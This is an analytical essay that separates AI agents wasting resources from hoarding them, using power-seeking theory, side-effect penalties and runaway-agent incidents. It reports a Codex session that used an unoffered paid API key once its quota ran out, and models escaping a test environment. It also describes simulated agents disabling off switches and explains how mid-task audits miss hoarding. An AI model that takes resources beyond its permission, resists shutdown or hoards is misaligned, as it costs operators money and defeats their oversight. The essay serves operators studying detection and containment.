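Overconsumption and hoarding can leave the operator with the same loss, so the bill alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The difference is how much the agent can still use afterwards. An agent that is careless with resources uses them up, while one that seeks them would presumably keep them. Most of the concepts for describing this difference come from research on power-seeking that is older than today's agents.

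### Power-seeking and the electrical grid

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. Power here means roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment, such as money, computers or passwords.

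The condition about objectives excludes ordinary mistakes. A system meant to make money on the stock market may lose money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise. Nobody intended the loss, but the system was pursuing the right goal and doing it badly.

A bad objective isn't enough to make a system power-seeking either. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This could do great harm, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as power-seeking, because the system isn't trying to gain or keep power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted people who tried to remove its influence over the grid.

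The accounting agent did its damage with access that the company had given it, and nothing in Churchill's account suggests that it tried to get more access or to hold on to what it had.

In the hacking example, though, the grid system would use the extra computers for its task and might give them up when the storm passed. So under this definition, an agent can seek power by taking something new, even if it doesn't keep it. Hoarding is one form of power-seeking, so a test for hoarding will miss some of the others.

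### Why most goals favor having more

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. These include tendencies to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

Agents have a reason to acquire resources because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter (Omohundro, *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). This applies even to a harmless goal like winning at chess. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot needs computing power for its algorithms and could use money for books and tutors, so it has a reason to get more of both. It also has a reason to get them early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

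The argument for efficiency starts from irrational preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro expects a system that can examine and change itself to remove flaws like this, as long as the repair doesn't use too many resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model mathematically why an agent would acquire resources. In their model, the world is divided into regions, and the agent's pool of resources determines what it can do in each one. The agent chooses the plan that leads to the final state it values most. A larger pool can add possible plans but never removes any, so it can't make the best plan worse. The agent will therefore take actions that enlarge the pool unless its goals give it a specific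 reason not to. This applies even in regions whose condition doesn't matter to it, which could harm anyone who lives there.

In the same model, resources have value only if the best plan includes an action that requires them. Every plan ends with the agent halting, and any resources left in the pool then are worth nothing. An agent whose only goal takes 5 of 100 units therefore has no reason to save the other 95 for later or to avoid wasting them. The theory predicts hoarding only if the agent has something to do after the task or is unsure how many resources the task will take.

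Researchers also dispute how well the theory applies to real systems. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the way leading arguments about AI risk rely on it. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to the theory, treats it as an empirical claim and allows that training might produce capable planners that never consider plans for gaining power.

### Turning power into a number

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a measure of how much power a situation gives an agent. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one to another. The agent's POWER in state *s* is

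POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The reward function *R* represents a goal by giving every state a reward. *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onward if it pursued that goal perfectly. The discount rate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E takes the average over a range of possible goals, because power is useful for many of them. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and had no choice about that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

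For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets whatever that state pays, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states, and stay in the one it prefers, gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With *m* states to choose from, the POWER is

*m*/(*m* + 1)

so ten choices give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99. Extra options always help, but each one helps less than the one before.

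Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. They also conjectured that optimal agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

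The theorems describe agents that make perfect decisions in a finite world they can fully observe. A language model that keeps retrying a broken tool is far from such an agent. The measure is still useful here because it depends on what an agent could do, not on how well it behaves.

### Whether waste is evidence against power-seeking

Omohundro's two drives suggest a quick argument that a wasteful agent isn't hoarding. An agent that valued resources would save them, so one that wasted them must not value them.

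This probabilistic argument works only if agents that hoard waste resources less often than other agents do. As an invented example, suppose that one agent in a hundred would hoard if it had the chance, and that hoarders waste resources in 5 percent of tasks while other agents do so in 10 percent. A wasteful run then lowers the chance that the agent is a hoarder from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, which is weak evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates.

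The gap may not be large, because valuing a resource doesn't make an agent good at managing it. Omohundro's claim about efficiency concerns advanced systems that can find and repair their own flaws, whereas current agents often misjudge their progress and can't see how much they have used. An agent that manages resources badly could both seek them and waste them.

Some resources, such as the unused part of a rate limit, can't be saved for later. An agent that cared a lot about computing power would have no reason to leave any unused, so we could infer nothing from its heavy use about what it would do with money, which can be saved.

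An agent can also gain power by spending. It might use up its entire budget to buy lasting access to a service. An investigator who looked only at the empty account might conclude that the agent had wasted its budget, although the agent could now do more than before.

Wasting a resource can even help an agent if it deprives a rival. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, to keep the seekers from using them to get in. Using up a shared budget could deprive a rival in the same way, though none of the runaway cases so far shows any sign of this.

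Saving resources is also not a sign of hoarding. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the exception of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. More commonly, an agent saves money by stopping when another attempt isn't worth its cost, but the operator keeps that money, not the agent.

Waste is the strongest evidence against hoarding when the agent could easily have kept the resource, had enough information to realize this, and used it up anyway for no benefit. Few reports of runaway agents establish all of this, and in most of them the agent had no way to save what it didn't use.

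### Two agents and one loss

Suppose an account holds 100 units and a task needs 5. Agent A overconsumes by using up 90. Agent B hoards by spending 5 and moving 85 to a place it can still reach after its normal access to the account ends. In both cases, the operator has 10 units left.

While the task is running, A's reach (the number of units it can still use) falls by 90. B's reach falls by only 5, because it can use the 85 units it moved as well as the 10 still in the account. When the task ends, normal access lapses. A's reach drops to zero, as it would have if A had done no work, but B can still use the 85 units it moved.

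POWER reflects this difference. Suppose one outcome requires no units, and each unit an agent can still use makes one more outcome possible. After access lapses, A has one possible outcome and a POWER of 0.5, while B has 86 and a POWER of 0.99. An agent that had spent 5 units and stopped would also have a POWER of 0.5.

Researchers have also designed penalties to discourage agents from doing needless damage, and two of these treat A and B very differently. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) observe that some tasks require damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, but that an agent doesn't have to break a vase to cross a room. They subtract a penalty for damage from the agent's reward, so that the agent does damage only when the task is worth it.

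Their penalty, relative reachability, compares the agent's current situation with a baseline, which might be the situation if it had done nothing. It is the average, over all states *x*, of

max(*B*(*x*) − *C*(*x*), 0)

where *B*(*x*) is how easily the agent could reach *x* from the baseline and *C*(*x*) is how easily it can reach *x* now. The maximum with zero means that only losses count. If the agent can reach more than before, the penalty is zero.

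Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses goals instead of states. For each of a set of extra goals, it compares how well the agent could pursue that goal after an action with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of

|*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

over the goals, where *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on goal *i*. The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. The extra goals needn't have anything to do with the task. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent a side effect.

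The table applies both ideas to the account, using units within reach in place of states and goals. The baseline is an agent that does nothing. Each penalty is the sum of its values at two moments, one during the task and one after access lapses.

| Agent | Reach during task | Reach afterwards | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
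| Spends 5 and stops | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A: burns 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B: spends 5, moves 85 | 95 | 85 | 5 | 90 |

If only losses count, B gets the same penalty as an agent that did the job perfectly, so the penalty would discourage overconsumption but not hoarding. Counting gains too would penalize B, but A and B would then have the same total, although A wasted the money and B still has it. An operator who wanted to know which failure had occurred would have to record losses and gains separately.

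Turner and colleagues decided to penalize gains in what an agent can achieve because of a related problem. If an agent expects people to shut it down, avoiding the shutdown increases what it can achieve, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where the agent could disable its off switch. When the penalty was measured against doing nothing, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains did not.

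People often want an agent to make them able to do more, but a penalty on gains would count against an agent that installs a useful tool or earns the operator 50 units. Whether to penalize gains is also a separate choice from whether to measure states or goals. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with and without a penalty for gains, so a designer could make relative reachability count gains too.

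The baseline matters as much as the penalty. Suppose we compare each outcome with the starting situation, in which the agent could reach all 100 units. When access lapses, the careful agent and A have both lost 100, while B has lost only 15, so both kinds of penalty would favor the hoarder. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. These agents prevented a change that should have happened, and the lapse of access in the account example is the same sort of change.

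Timing can also hide hoarding. Until access lapses, B can reach just as much as the careful agent, so an audit during the task would find nothing wrong. Turner and colleagues found a similar problem in the simplest version of attainable utility preservation, which looks only one step ahead. An agent could disable its off switch for a penalty of 1, when the full penalty would have been 250 at the discount rate in their experiments. Their remedy was to simulate further ahead, to the point where the off switch would have taken effect. In the account example, the comparison between B and the careful agent has to continue past the end of the task.

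Both measures also miss the operator's immediate loss in this example, because they track only the resources the agent can reach. B's transfer takes 85 units from the operator immediately, but no penalty appears until access lapses. A designer would need to track the resources the operator can reach as well.

So far this is mostly theory. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the exact values with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works, which guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

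### Four questions for an operator

An operator with a surprising bill can't calculate anyone's POWER, but the example suggests some practical questions.

A sensible first step is to check what remains at the end of the task. A leaves only a bill, and B leaves 85 units. Money is the easiest to check, but the inventory should also include running machines, new accounts, copied keys and scheduled jobs, since any of these could be useful later.

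Next, the operator needs to know who controls whatever remains. The DN42 agent's duplicated servers kept running, but they were leftovers rather than a hoard, because they were in the operator's AWS account and the operator shut them down. An agent that stored a password could still use an account in someone else's name, so the operator should ask who could use the resource once the agent's normal access has ended.

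Cancelling the task also helps tell the two apart. Agent B might have moved the 85 units as a reserve in case the task needed more than expected. If so, it should return them after the cancellation. If it moves them again or conceals them, that explanation no longer holds. An operator can try this on a practice task before trusting an agent with a real account.

Evidence of hoarding would be a new action by the agent to hold on to the resource. Consumption that continues after a cancellation isn't proof, because a script can keep running without any agent choosing to keep anything. The AI Scientist's self-launching script, for example, would have gone on making copies whether or not anyone still wanted the experiment.

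Finally, the operator can ask whether the use was connected to the task. The accounting agent's calls were useless, but each was part of an attempt to repair a record. Use with no connection to the task needs a different explanation. But a connection doesn't rule out hoarding, since Omohundro's chess robot gathers money in order to play better chess.

The DN42 agent shows why the answers have to be read together. It rented far too much, but it wasn't building up a reserve of its own. It kept idle machines ready for later use, which alone would suggest hoarding, but that use was within the same task. The machines were also in the operator's account, and the reports don't describe any attempt to keep them when the operator stepped in.

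### The Codex session that used a paid key

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a case from July 2026 that is harder to classify. The poster had divided a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, which ran on a ChatGPT subscription, and told each to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions ruled out using the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the paid API, because the poster hadn't planned to use it.

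According to the user, one session reached its subscription limit and then wrote scripts that called the API directly, using a key from a settings file belonging to the user's application. On July 19 the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They could also send requests to Google's Gemini models, and some of that work appeared on the user's Google bill. The user couldn't separate those charges from the application's own because both used the same Gemini key.

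The user first wrote that the key was in the session's working folder. According to a later correction, it was at the top of the project, several levels above, so Codex had gone further to get it than the original post suggested. Codex's log recorded none of the paid calls because the scripts ran as separate programs. The user found the calls on the billing page.

The user thought the session had competently pursued its goal by a route nobody had asked it to take, and did not regard this as a malfunction. The user had expected it to stop before spending money because another coding agent, Claude Code, had always done so. In the post, the user also compared the case to a much larger incident that month, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, the user saw a model under pressure to reach a goal and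 using whatever it could access.

Others in the thread disagreed about what was at fault. One called it a "governance gap", because access to a key had in effect counted as permission to spend. The user thought that was the best summary in the thread. Another called it "user-error" and compared the exposed key to an unprotected treasure chest. A third pointed out that the same habit is useful when Codex can't connect to GitHub one way and tries another. The user agreed, but noted that none of those alternatives costs money.

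The order of events is less certain than the post implies. The line numbers the user cites put the first draft of a script at the very start of the transcript and the limit message at the very end. Unless the transcript is out of order or begins after an earlier limit message, the agent was already writing scripts for the paid API before it ran out of quota. It may have chosen the API for speed or convenience rather than to get around the limit.

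The four questions have fairly clear answers either way, and they show that this was not hoarding. The scripts and their results stayed in the project, but the user reports no new account, key or balance that the session could use later. The user controlled what remained and could cut off access by replacing the key. The session stopped at the limit message, and the post describes no attempt to resist when the user stopped the Codex processes. The paid calls did the analysis the user had asked for.

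It may not have been overconsumption either. The requests averaged about 32,000 tokens and 24 cents each, which could be a reasonable price for detailed analysis of images and video. The user's complaint was about permission, and an agent can use resources without permission while using only as much as the task needs.

In one respect the session came closer to power-seeking than any of the runaway loops, because it took a resource that nobody had offered it. Carlsmith's possible examples of power-seeking include getting access to money and additional computing power when the designers don't intend it. Like the imagined grid system that hacks into other computers, the session used what it took for its task. If doing nothing meant waiting for the quota to reset on July 25, the paid key increased what the session could do. Of the two side-effect penalties, only the one on gains would count that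 increase.

By contrast, *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training Alibaba's ROME model, describes an agent that diverted computing capacity from training to a purpose that was neither requested nor required for its task.

### Reading intent from behavior

One objection is that nobody can observe an agent's intent. Hoarding involves a purpose, but in a cloud account, a server that an agent forgot to switch off looks the same as one it left running for its own use.

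Carlsmith has the same difficulty with power-seeking, because identifying it as misaligned requires tracing the behavior to a problem with the system's objectives. Carlsmith admits having no rigorous way to do this and doubts that the line will always be easy to draw. As a rough guide, Carlsmith suggests that misaligned behavior is unintended but competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation.

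Competence helps distinguish the Codex session from the accounting agent. The session checked that it could reach OpenAI's servers, and it designed one script so that it would not run until 1,367 earlier results were complete. The accounting agent repeated a correction that kept failing. Competence can rule out a breakdown, but it doesn't show whom the work was meant to benefit, because a competent agent may still be working for the user.

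Under Turner and colleagues' definition, an action seeks POWER if it leads to states with more options, whatever the agent's intent. But the definition also covers a lot of good behavior that operators wouldn't want to discourage. During the task in the account example, the agent that spends 5 units seeks more POWER than the one that spends 90, because it leaves more in the account.

For many practical purposes, intent doesn't matter. The operator should recover agent B's 85 units whether B moved them deliberately or because of a bug, and bank records are enough to find them. Intent matters more for predicting what the agent will do next time. The operator can look for evidence of intent by changing the conditions and observing how the agent's behavior changes.

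An operator can test for hoarding by giving an agent the same task many times in three versions. In the first, unused units expire when the task ends. In the second, they stay in the operator's account. In the third, the agent can move them somewhere it can reach later. An agent that only overconsumes should use about as much in every version, while one that hoards should move units in the third version and may use fewer there because it has a reason to save them.

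This would take many runs because token use varies widely between runs. An agent that recognized the exercise as a test might also behave better than usual. Asking the agent for its reasons wouldn't replace the test, because Shayegani and colleagues found agents whose actions didn't match their reasoning. Still, if an agent moved units whenever it could reach them later, and never otherwise, the pattern would be unlikely to be an accident.

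## How the risks compare

In the account example, the operator had 10 units left whether the agent burned the other 90 or spent 5 and moved 85. Nobody can recover burned units, but they can do no further harm. The operator may get the moved units back, but until then the agent can use them to gain more.

| | Overconsumption | Hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| How the loss grows | With the spending rate and the time that passes | Can compound if the agent reinvests its gains |
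| What ends it | An empty budget, a hard cap, or someone stopping the run | Someone finding and recovering what the agent kept |
| How visible it is | A large bill, though often a late one | Possibly nothing unusual until the task is over |
| Whether the agent resists being stopped | Not usually, though a persistent agent might | Likely, if it has plans for the resources |
| Who pays | The operator, sometimes the provider, and other users of a shared service | The operator first, then anyone whose resources the agent takes next |
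| Whether people can undo the loss | A refund moves the cost to the provider, but the computing time is gone | Yes, while the resources exist and someone can reach them |

The hoarding column rests mostly on theory. For runaway bills there are figures to work with.

### The most a runaway bill can reach

An operator's loss from charges can't exceed the smaller of two amounts:

loss ≤ min(*C*, *r* · *D*)

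*C* is the hard cap, *r* is the agent's highest spending rate, and *D* is the time from the start of the runaway until the charges stop. Without a hard cap, only *r* and *D* limit the loss.

The DN42 agent spent $6,531 in about a day, or roughly $272 an hour. The accounting agent in the Mandiant case spent about $50,000 in under an hour. At that rate, a full day would have cost more than $1.2 million.

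A low rate of spending can do as much damage as a high one if nobody is monitoring it. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* retells a story about four agents that exchanged messages in an internal research tool. The dashboard showed nothing wrong for eleven days, and the team learned of the problem from a monthly invoice with $47,000 of model charges. These agents spent about $178 an hour, a third less than the DN42 agent, but they cost seven times as much in total because they ran eleven times as long.

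Thefts of model access show how quickly charges can build up on an ordinary account, although they are not overconsumption. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in a single day after attackers took its access keys. GajShield, a security vendor, describes the theft of a key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The key reportedly worked for about three weeks, and the thieves used about $600,000 in credits.

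| Case | Cause | Loss | Duration | Average per hour | Time to reach a $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Runaway | $50,000 | Under an hour | Over $50,000 | About a minute |
| DN42 agent | Runaway | $6,531 | 1 day | $272 | 3.7 hours |
| Four research agents | Runaway | $47,000 | 11 days | $178 | 5.6 hours |
| Three-person agency | Stolen keys | $14,000 | 1 day | $583 | 1.7 hours |
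| METR | Stolen key | $600,000 | 3 weeks | $1,190 | 50 minutes |

Some thefts run up charges even faster. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, or over $4,000 an hour. The accounting agent ran up charges at a higher rate than that without any theft.

These rates are averages, but the bound depends on the highest rate. The DN42 agent kept adding copies of its machines, so it was probably spending faster at the end of the day than at the start. If its rate rose steadily from zero, it would have reached about $544 an hour after 24 hours. A second day of the same growth would have brought the total to about $26,000, four times the first day's bill. The agent's AWS key was due to expire the following week, but that would only have prevented new orders, and the machines already running would have kept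 costing money.

An operator can sometimes work out the highest possible rate of spending in advance. For example, if a provider limits an account to two million input tokens a minute, at $5 per million, the account's input can cost at most $600 an hour, or $14,400 a day, whatever an agent does. Output tokens and other paid services would need the same calculation.

The cap has to cover every account the agent can charge. The Codex session that used a paid key had a firm limit on its subscription, but the $453 of charges went to a separate API account that the limit did not cover. With several accounts, *C* is the sum of their caps, so it is unlimited if any account has no cap.

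The bound also applies only to charges. The accounting agent disrupted live transactions, which could have cost the company and its customers either more than $50,000 or less.

### Why kept resources can escape the bound

If an agent keeps what it takes and puts it to use, neither part of the bound holds. A cap limits what leaves the operator's account, but it has no effect on what the agent later earns elsewhere. Suppose an agent moves *K* dollars out of an account and earns a return of *g* per week, all of which it reinvests. After *t* weeks it has

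*K* · (1 + *g*)^*t*

dollars. With $1,000 and a return of 10 percent a week, it would have about $142,000 after a year. The operator's cap worked perfectly in this example, and the operator lost only $1,000. The remaining risk is what the agent can do with the other $141,000, and to whom.

When an agent overconsumes, the delay before the operator stops it usually depends on how often the operator checks. An agent with its own money could also lengthen this delay by renting machines under another account, so that stopping the original run would not stop the agent. More resources would then give it more time to gain resources.

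The 10 percent weekly return is an invented figure, and a real agent might earn nothing. But there is at least one known way to turn computing access into money. InfoQ points out that thieves with a stolen cloud key can immediately resell the use of its models, without running any machines of their own. An agent might do the same and reinvest the proceeds in more access, but this is conjecture based on what people already do.

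*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats money, energy and computing power as all-purpose resources, which increase an agent's power because they help it pursue any goal it might set itself. The paper cautions that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Unused API credits don't help an agent that needs a password, and some credits expire and become useless.

Many hoards would therefore stay small. If agent B in the account example leaves its 85 units untouched, it has cost the operator no more than agent A did, and the operator can still recover them. Returns would also tend to fall as an agent ran out of good opportunities, or as people noticed it. Hoarding is worrying because nobody can calculate the maximum loss in advance, as an operator can for a runaway agent with a cap.

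### Detection and resistance

Runaway consumption eventually appears on a bill, though a billing page can lag by a day and an invoice by a month. Hoarding may not produce an unusual bill. If an agent diverted 5 percent of its budget from every task, the amount would be well within the normal variation between runs, so only an inventory of what the agent controlled would reveal the loss.

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to defeat the people containing it. Overconsumption is usually more like contamination. Neither the DN42 agent nor the accounting agent is reported to have resisted when people stepped in.

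This difference is less reliable than it looks, because an agent that doesn't want to keep anything can still have a reason to avoid being switched off: it can't finish its task once it is off. In the small simulated world that Krakovna and colleagues used, some agents disabled their off switch to keep earning reward. A coding agent trained to work around obstacles might treat a terminated process as an obstacle and restart it. Stopping a runaway is easy only if the agent, or the program around it, accepts the interruption.

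### Who pays the bill

By default the account holder owes the money, and any relief is up to the provider. AWS waived 71 percent of the DN42 charge after negotiation. Google had offered no reduction to the Mexican firm with the $82,314 bill when Maruccia wrote about it. Google Cloud's billing support sent the user with the looping AI Studio program to a public forum. These cases are too few to estimate the chances of a refund, and they come from people who made their losses public, which may have affected how providers treated them.

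AWS forgave most of an accidental bill while Google had not reduced a fraudulent one, even though an operator who chose to run an agent might seem to deserve less sympathy than a victim of theft. The amounts, companies and facts of the two cases differ, so they can't establish a policy, but they do show that customers who did nothing wrong aren't guaranteed a refund.

According to InfoQ, the DN42 operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". Even if the agent was faulty, a person or a company had to pay, because the agent had no money of its own.

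A refund only shifts the loss to the provider. AWS had already supplied the machines and electricity, and it bore the cost of running them. Under a flat-rate subscription, the provider bears the extra cost from the start, which is why Anthropic barred OpenClaw from its flat-rate plans. Providers may then recover these costs by raising prices or lowering limits for everyone.

If an agent uses up an organization's rate limit, other users whose requests fail lose time and perhaps customers, but they have no charge to dispute. Hoarding could harm a much wider group, because an agent that acquires resources beyond its operator's account takes them from people who never chose to use the agent.

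### Whether waste alone could be catastrophic

A $14,000 bill may be a catastrophe for a three-person agency. The larger question is whether agents that waste resources without keeping any could cause many deaths or lasting damage to a society. None of the runaways described so far came close to doing so. Carlsmith bases the case for existential risk on power-seeking, but acknowledges, using the example of an electrical grid, that a system could do great harm without seeking power.

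The case for a larger disaster is conjecture, but it combines things that do happen. For example, many agents run on the same model and software, so they can fail together. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of running away on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents run away each day, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If all of them fail whenever a shared service returns a certain error, and this happens one day in a thousand, the average is still ten a day, but all 10,000 run away on the same day. At the DN42 agent's rate, they would spend $2.7 million an hour in total.

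There is some evidence that faults recur across installations. Hou and colleagues found a loop with no limit in an NVIDIA blueprint that other developers start from, and users of Claude Code filed at least ten similar reports about one compaction bug. But these failures were spread over time, so they don't show that thousands of agents would fail in the same hour.

The harm would be worse if people's safety depended on the exhausted service. For example, a hospital might use a hosted model to sort urgent cases, or an emergency line might use one to translate calls. Many runaway agents could take up the capacity that both need. A patient could be permanently harmed even if the agents' bill was small, so the bound on charges does not bound this risk. The risk would be smaller if the hospital had reserved capacity or staff who could do the work without the model.

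Speed makes both problems worse. If agents are spending $50,000 an hour, they spend $12,500 in the 15 minutes an engineer might take to respond. If they have also pushed a service into a metastable failure, stopping them does not restore it, because other programs' retries can keep it overloaded.

However, agents that burn resources eventually run out of them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group, made this argument about AI systems that never stop optimizing, saying that nobody would pay the electricity bill. The argument works well for prepaid accounts but less well for cloud accounts that extend credit. The agency with the $14,000 charge had run up roughly a thousand times its usual monthly bill before anything stopped the spending.

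Physical capacity is a firmer limit. Agents that overload their model provider also slow themselves down, because they need it for their next action. This limit doesn't apply when they overload a different service, such as a hospital's booking system.

The other main argument against catastrophe is that stopping the agents limits the harm. It ends the charges, as long as nothing the agents started is still running. A failed service may stay down after the agents stop, but metastable outages in Huang's survey most often lasted four to ten hours. An outage that long could kill people who depended on the service. It would probably not do lasting damage to a whole society unless many essential services failed together and had no other way to operate.

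Waste alone therefore seems able to cause a serious accident but unlikely to cause anything on the scale Carlsmith has in mind. This assumes the agents stay within the resources they already have.

### When an agent can never be sure it has finished

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an agent with a modest goal might not stay within them. Bostrom called the outcome infrastructure profusion, in which an AI system turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. The reading-group post illustrates the argument with an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips:

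1. The agent makes what appear to be ten paperclips.
2. It can't be completely certain, because its count, its memory or its cameras might be wrong.
3. Another check would make it slightly more certain, and its goal gives no weight to what the check costs.
4. Checking is therefore always better than stopping, and the agent uses up its budget on checks.
5. More computers and better instruments would allow further checks, so the agent sets out to get them.

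The first four steps describe overconsumption. At the fifth, the agent begins to acquire resources, although its goal hasn't changed and resources are still only a means to it. If the argument is right, overconsumption and resource acquisition can be stages of a single process.

The risk of endless checking depends heavily on the agent treating checks as free. Suppose that ten good paperclips are worth $100, and that the agent starts with a 1 percent chance of having made a mistake. Each check costs one cent and halves that chance by finding and fixing errors. The first check is worth 50 cents and the sixth about 1.6 cents, but the seventh is worth only about 0.8 cents, so an agent that counts the cost stops after six, with a 1 in 6,400 chance of a mistake. An agent that ignores the cost has a reason to make the seventh check and every check after that.

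The agent must also be able to raise its own limit. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) analyzes a decision-maker who draws options at random and keeps the best one. The expected result improves with every extra draw, and being certain of having found the best option would take infinitely many draws. Yet this decision-maker always stops because it runs out of resources and can't get more. Bostrom's agent also seeks certainty but treats the limit as something it can change. Most of the danger comes from that difference, which concerns the agent's abilities and access as much as its goal.

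The notes to the reading-group post suggest that short time horizons would make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile. Whether an agent has a short horizon depends partly on how its instruction is worded. An agent told to index a network "as soon as possible" will deliver the index quickly, but then it loses nothing by checking it forever. If only the state of the index on Friday evening counts, checking after that has no value. The agent could still take too many resources before the deadline, although it would have less time to benefit from a large investment.

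An agent can also aim for a result that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. One commenter on the post suggested that an agent could settle for being 89 to 95 percent certain, and proposed limits on its energy and computing time as well. But the target has to be achievable. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a simple model of a satisficing agent kept exploring without settling when its satisfaction level was too high. Suppose an agent must be 99.99 percent certain, but its only camera leaves a 1 in 1,000 doubt that looking again can't remove. The target was meant to let the agent stop, but it now gives the agent a reason to acquire more resources, such as a better camera.

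The same commenter acknowledged that Bostrom considers similar restrictions at length and concludes that constraining such a system would still be extremely difficult. Part of the difficulty is that a target of 95 percent sets a minimum and does not rule out wasteful ways of meeting it. An agent could meet the target by counting ten paperclips twice or by building a laboratory, and only a preference for using fewer resources would make it choose to count.

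The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the post quotes, argues that an intelligent system wouldn't naturally want to take over, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He says stories of AI domination attribute human, and particularly male, ambitions to machines. This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems want power, but the paperclip argument doesn't depend on that assumption. It requires only that an agent have a task it can never regard as finished.

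Some tasks are easier to regard as finished than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but it is much harder to be sure that an index of a network is complete when the network changes every hour.

Today's agents don't consistently behave like the paperclip maker. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested without a budget tracker often stopped well short of their limit because an answer seemed good enough. Some models in the BioBlue experiments drifted into maximizing one quantity without limit, but they were small and couldn't acquire anything outside the simulation.

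The Codex session that found a paid API key is closer to Bostrom's fifth step, but it was analyzing new images and video rather than repeatedly checking finished work. A clearer example would be an agent that finished its task, used up its budget on further checks, and then looked for another account to charge.

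## Limits on spending, and why hoarding needs different remedies

Most spending limits fail even when an agent charges only one account, because they count something other than money or take effect only after the money is spent. A limit on one account also does little to stop an agent that can charge another.

### What each limit counts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, compared eight agent frameworks and found that all offered turn and time limits but none had a built-in budget in money. Some developers therefore use a turn limit to control spending. Khan tested this approach on agents in a retry loop with a budget of about half a cent. In the worst case, an agent with only a turn limit spent almost 14 times its budget, because some models write much more per turn than others.

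Time limits have the same weakness. One minute of the accounting agent's run cost more than $800, while a minute of the DN42 agent's run cost about $4.50. Stopping the agent also doesn't end the charges for machines it has rented.

A repeated-call detector ends a run when the agent keeps making the same call. A detector that compares the exact text will miss an agent that rewords each request, and it may also stop a properly working agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished. The detector in *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts calls into a standard form before comparing them and also checks whether the task's records have changed. This works for a customer-service agent whose results appear in an order database, but an open-ended research task has no such record of progress.

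Some programs add up the cost of calls as they return and refuse further calls once the total passes the budget. Because the price of a call is known only after it finishes, these counters can allow one call too many. In another of Khan's tests, with a budget of two cents, two such counters overspent in all 30 runs, as did three frameworks with turn limits. For a single agent with a budget of $1,000, one extra call might add only 50 cents. The error is more serious when many agents have calls in progress at once.

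An operator can also tie a budget to a credential, for example by giving each agent its own API key with a spending limit. This works only if the agent has no other way to spend, such as the paid key that the Codex session found.

Khan considers limits enforced by the provider stronger than anything in the customer's own software, because the agent's code can't bypass them. But they cover only that provider's charges, and a cap on a whole account doesn't stop one agent from spending the money meant for ten others.

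### Why alerts come late

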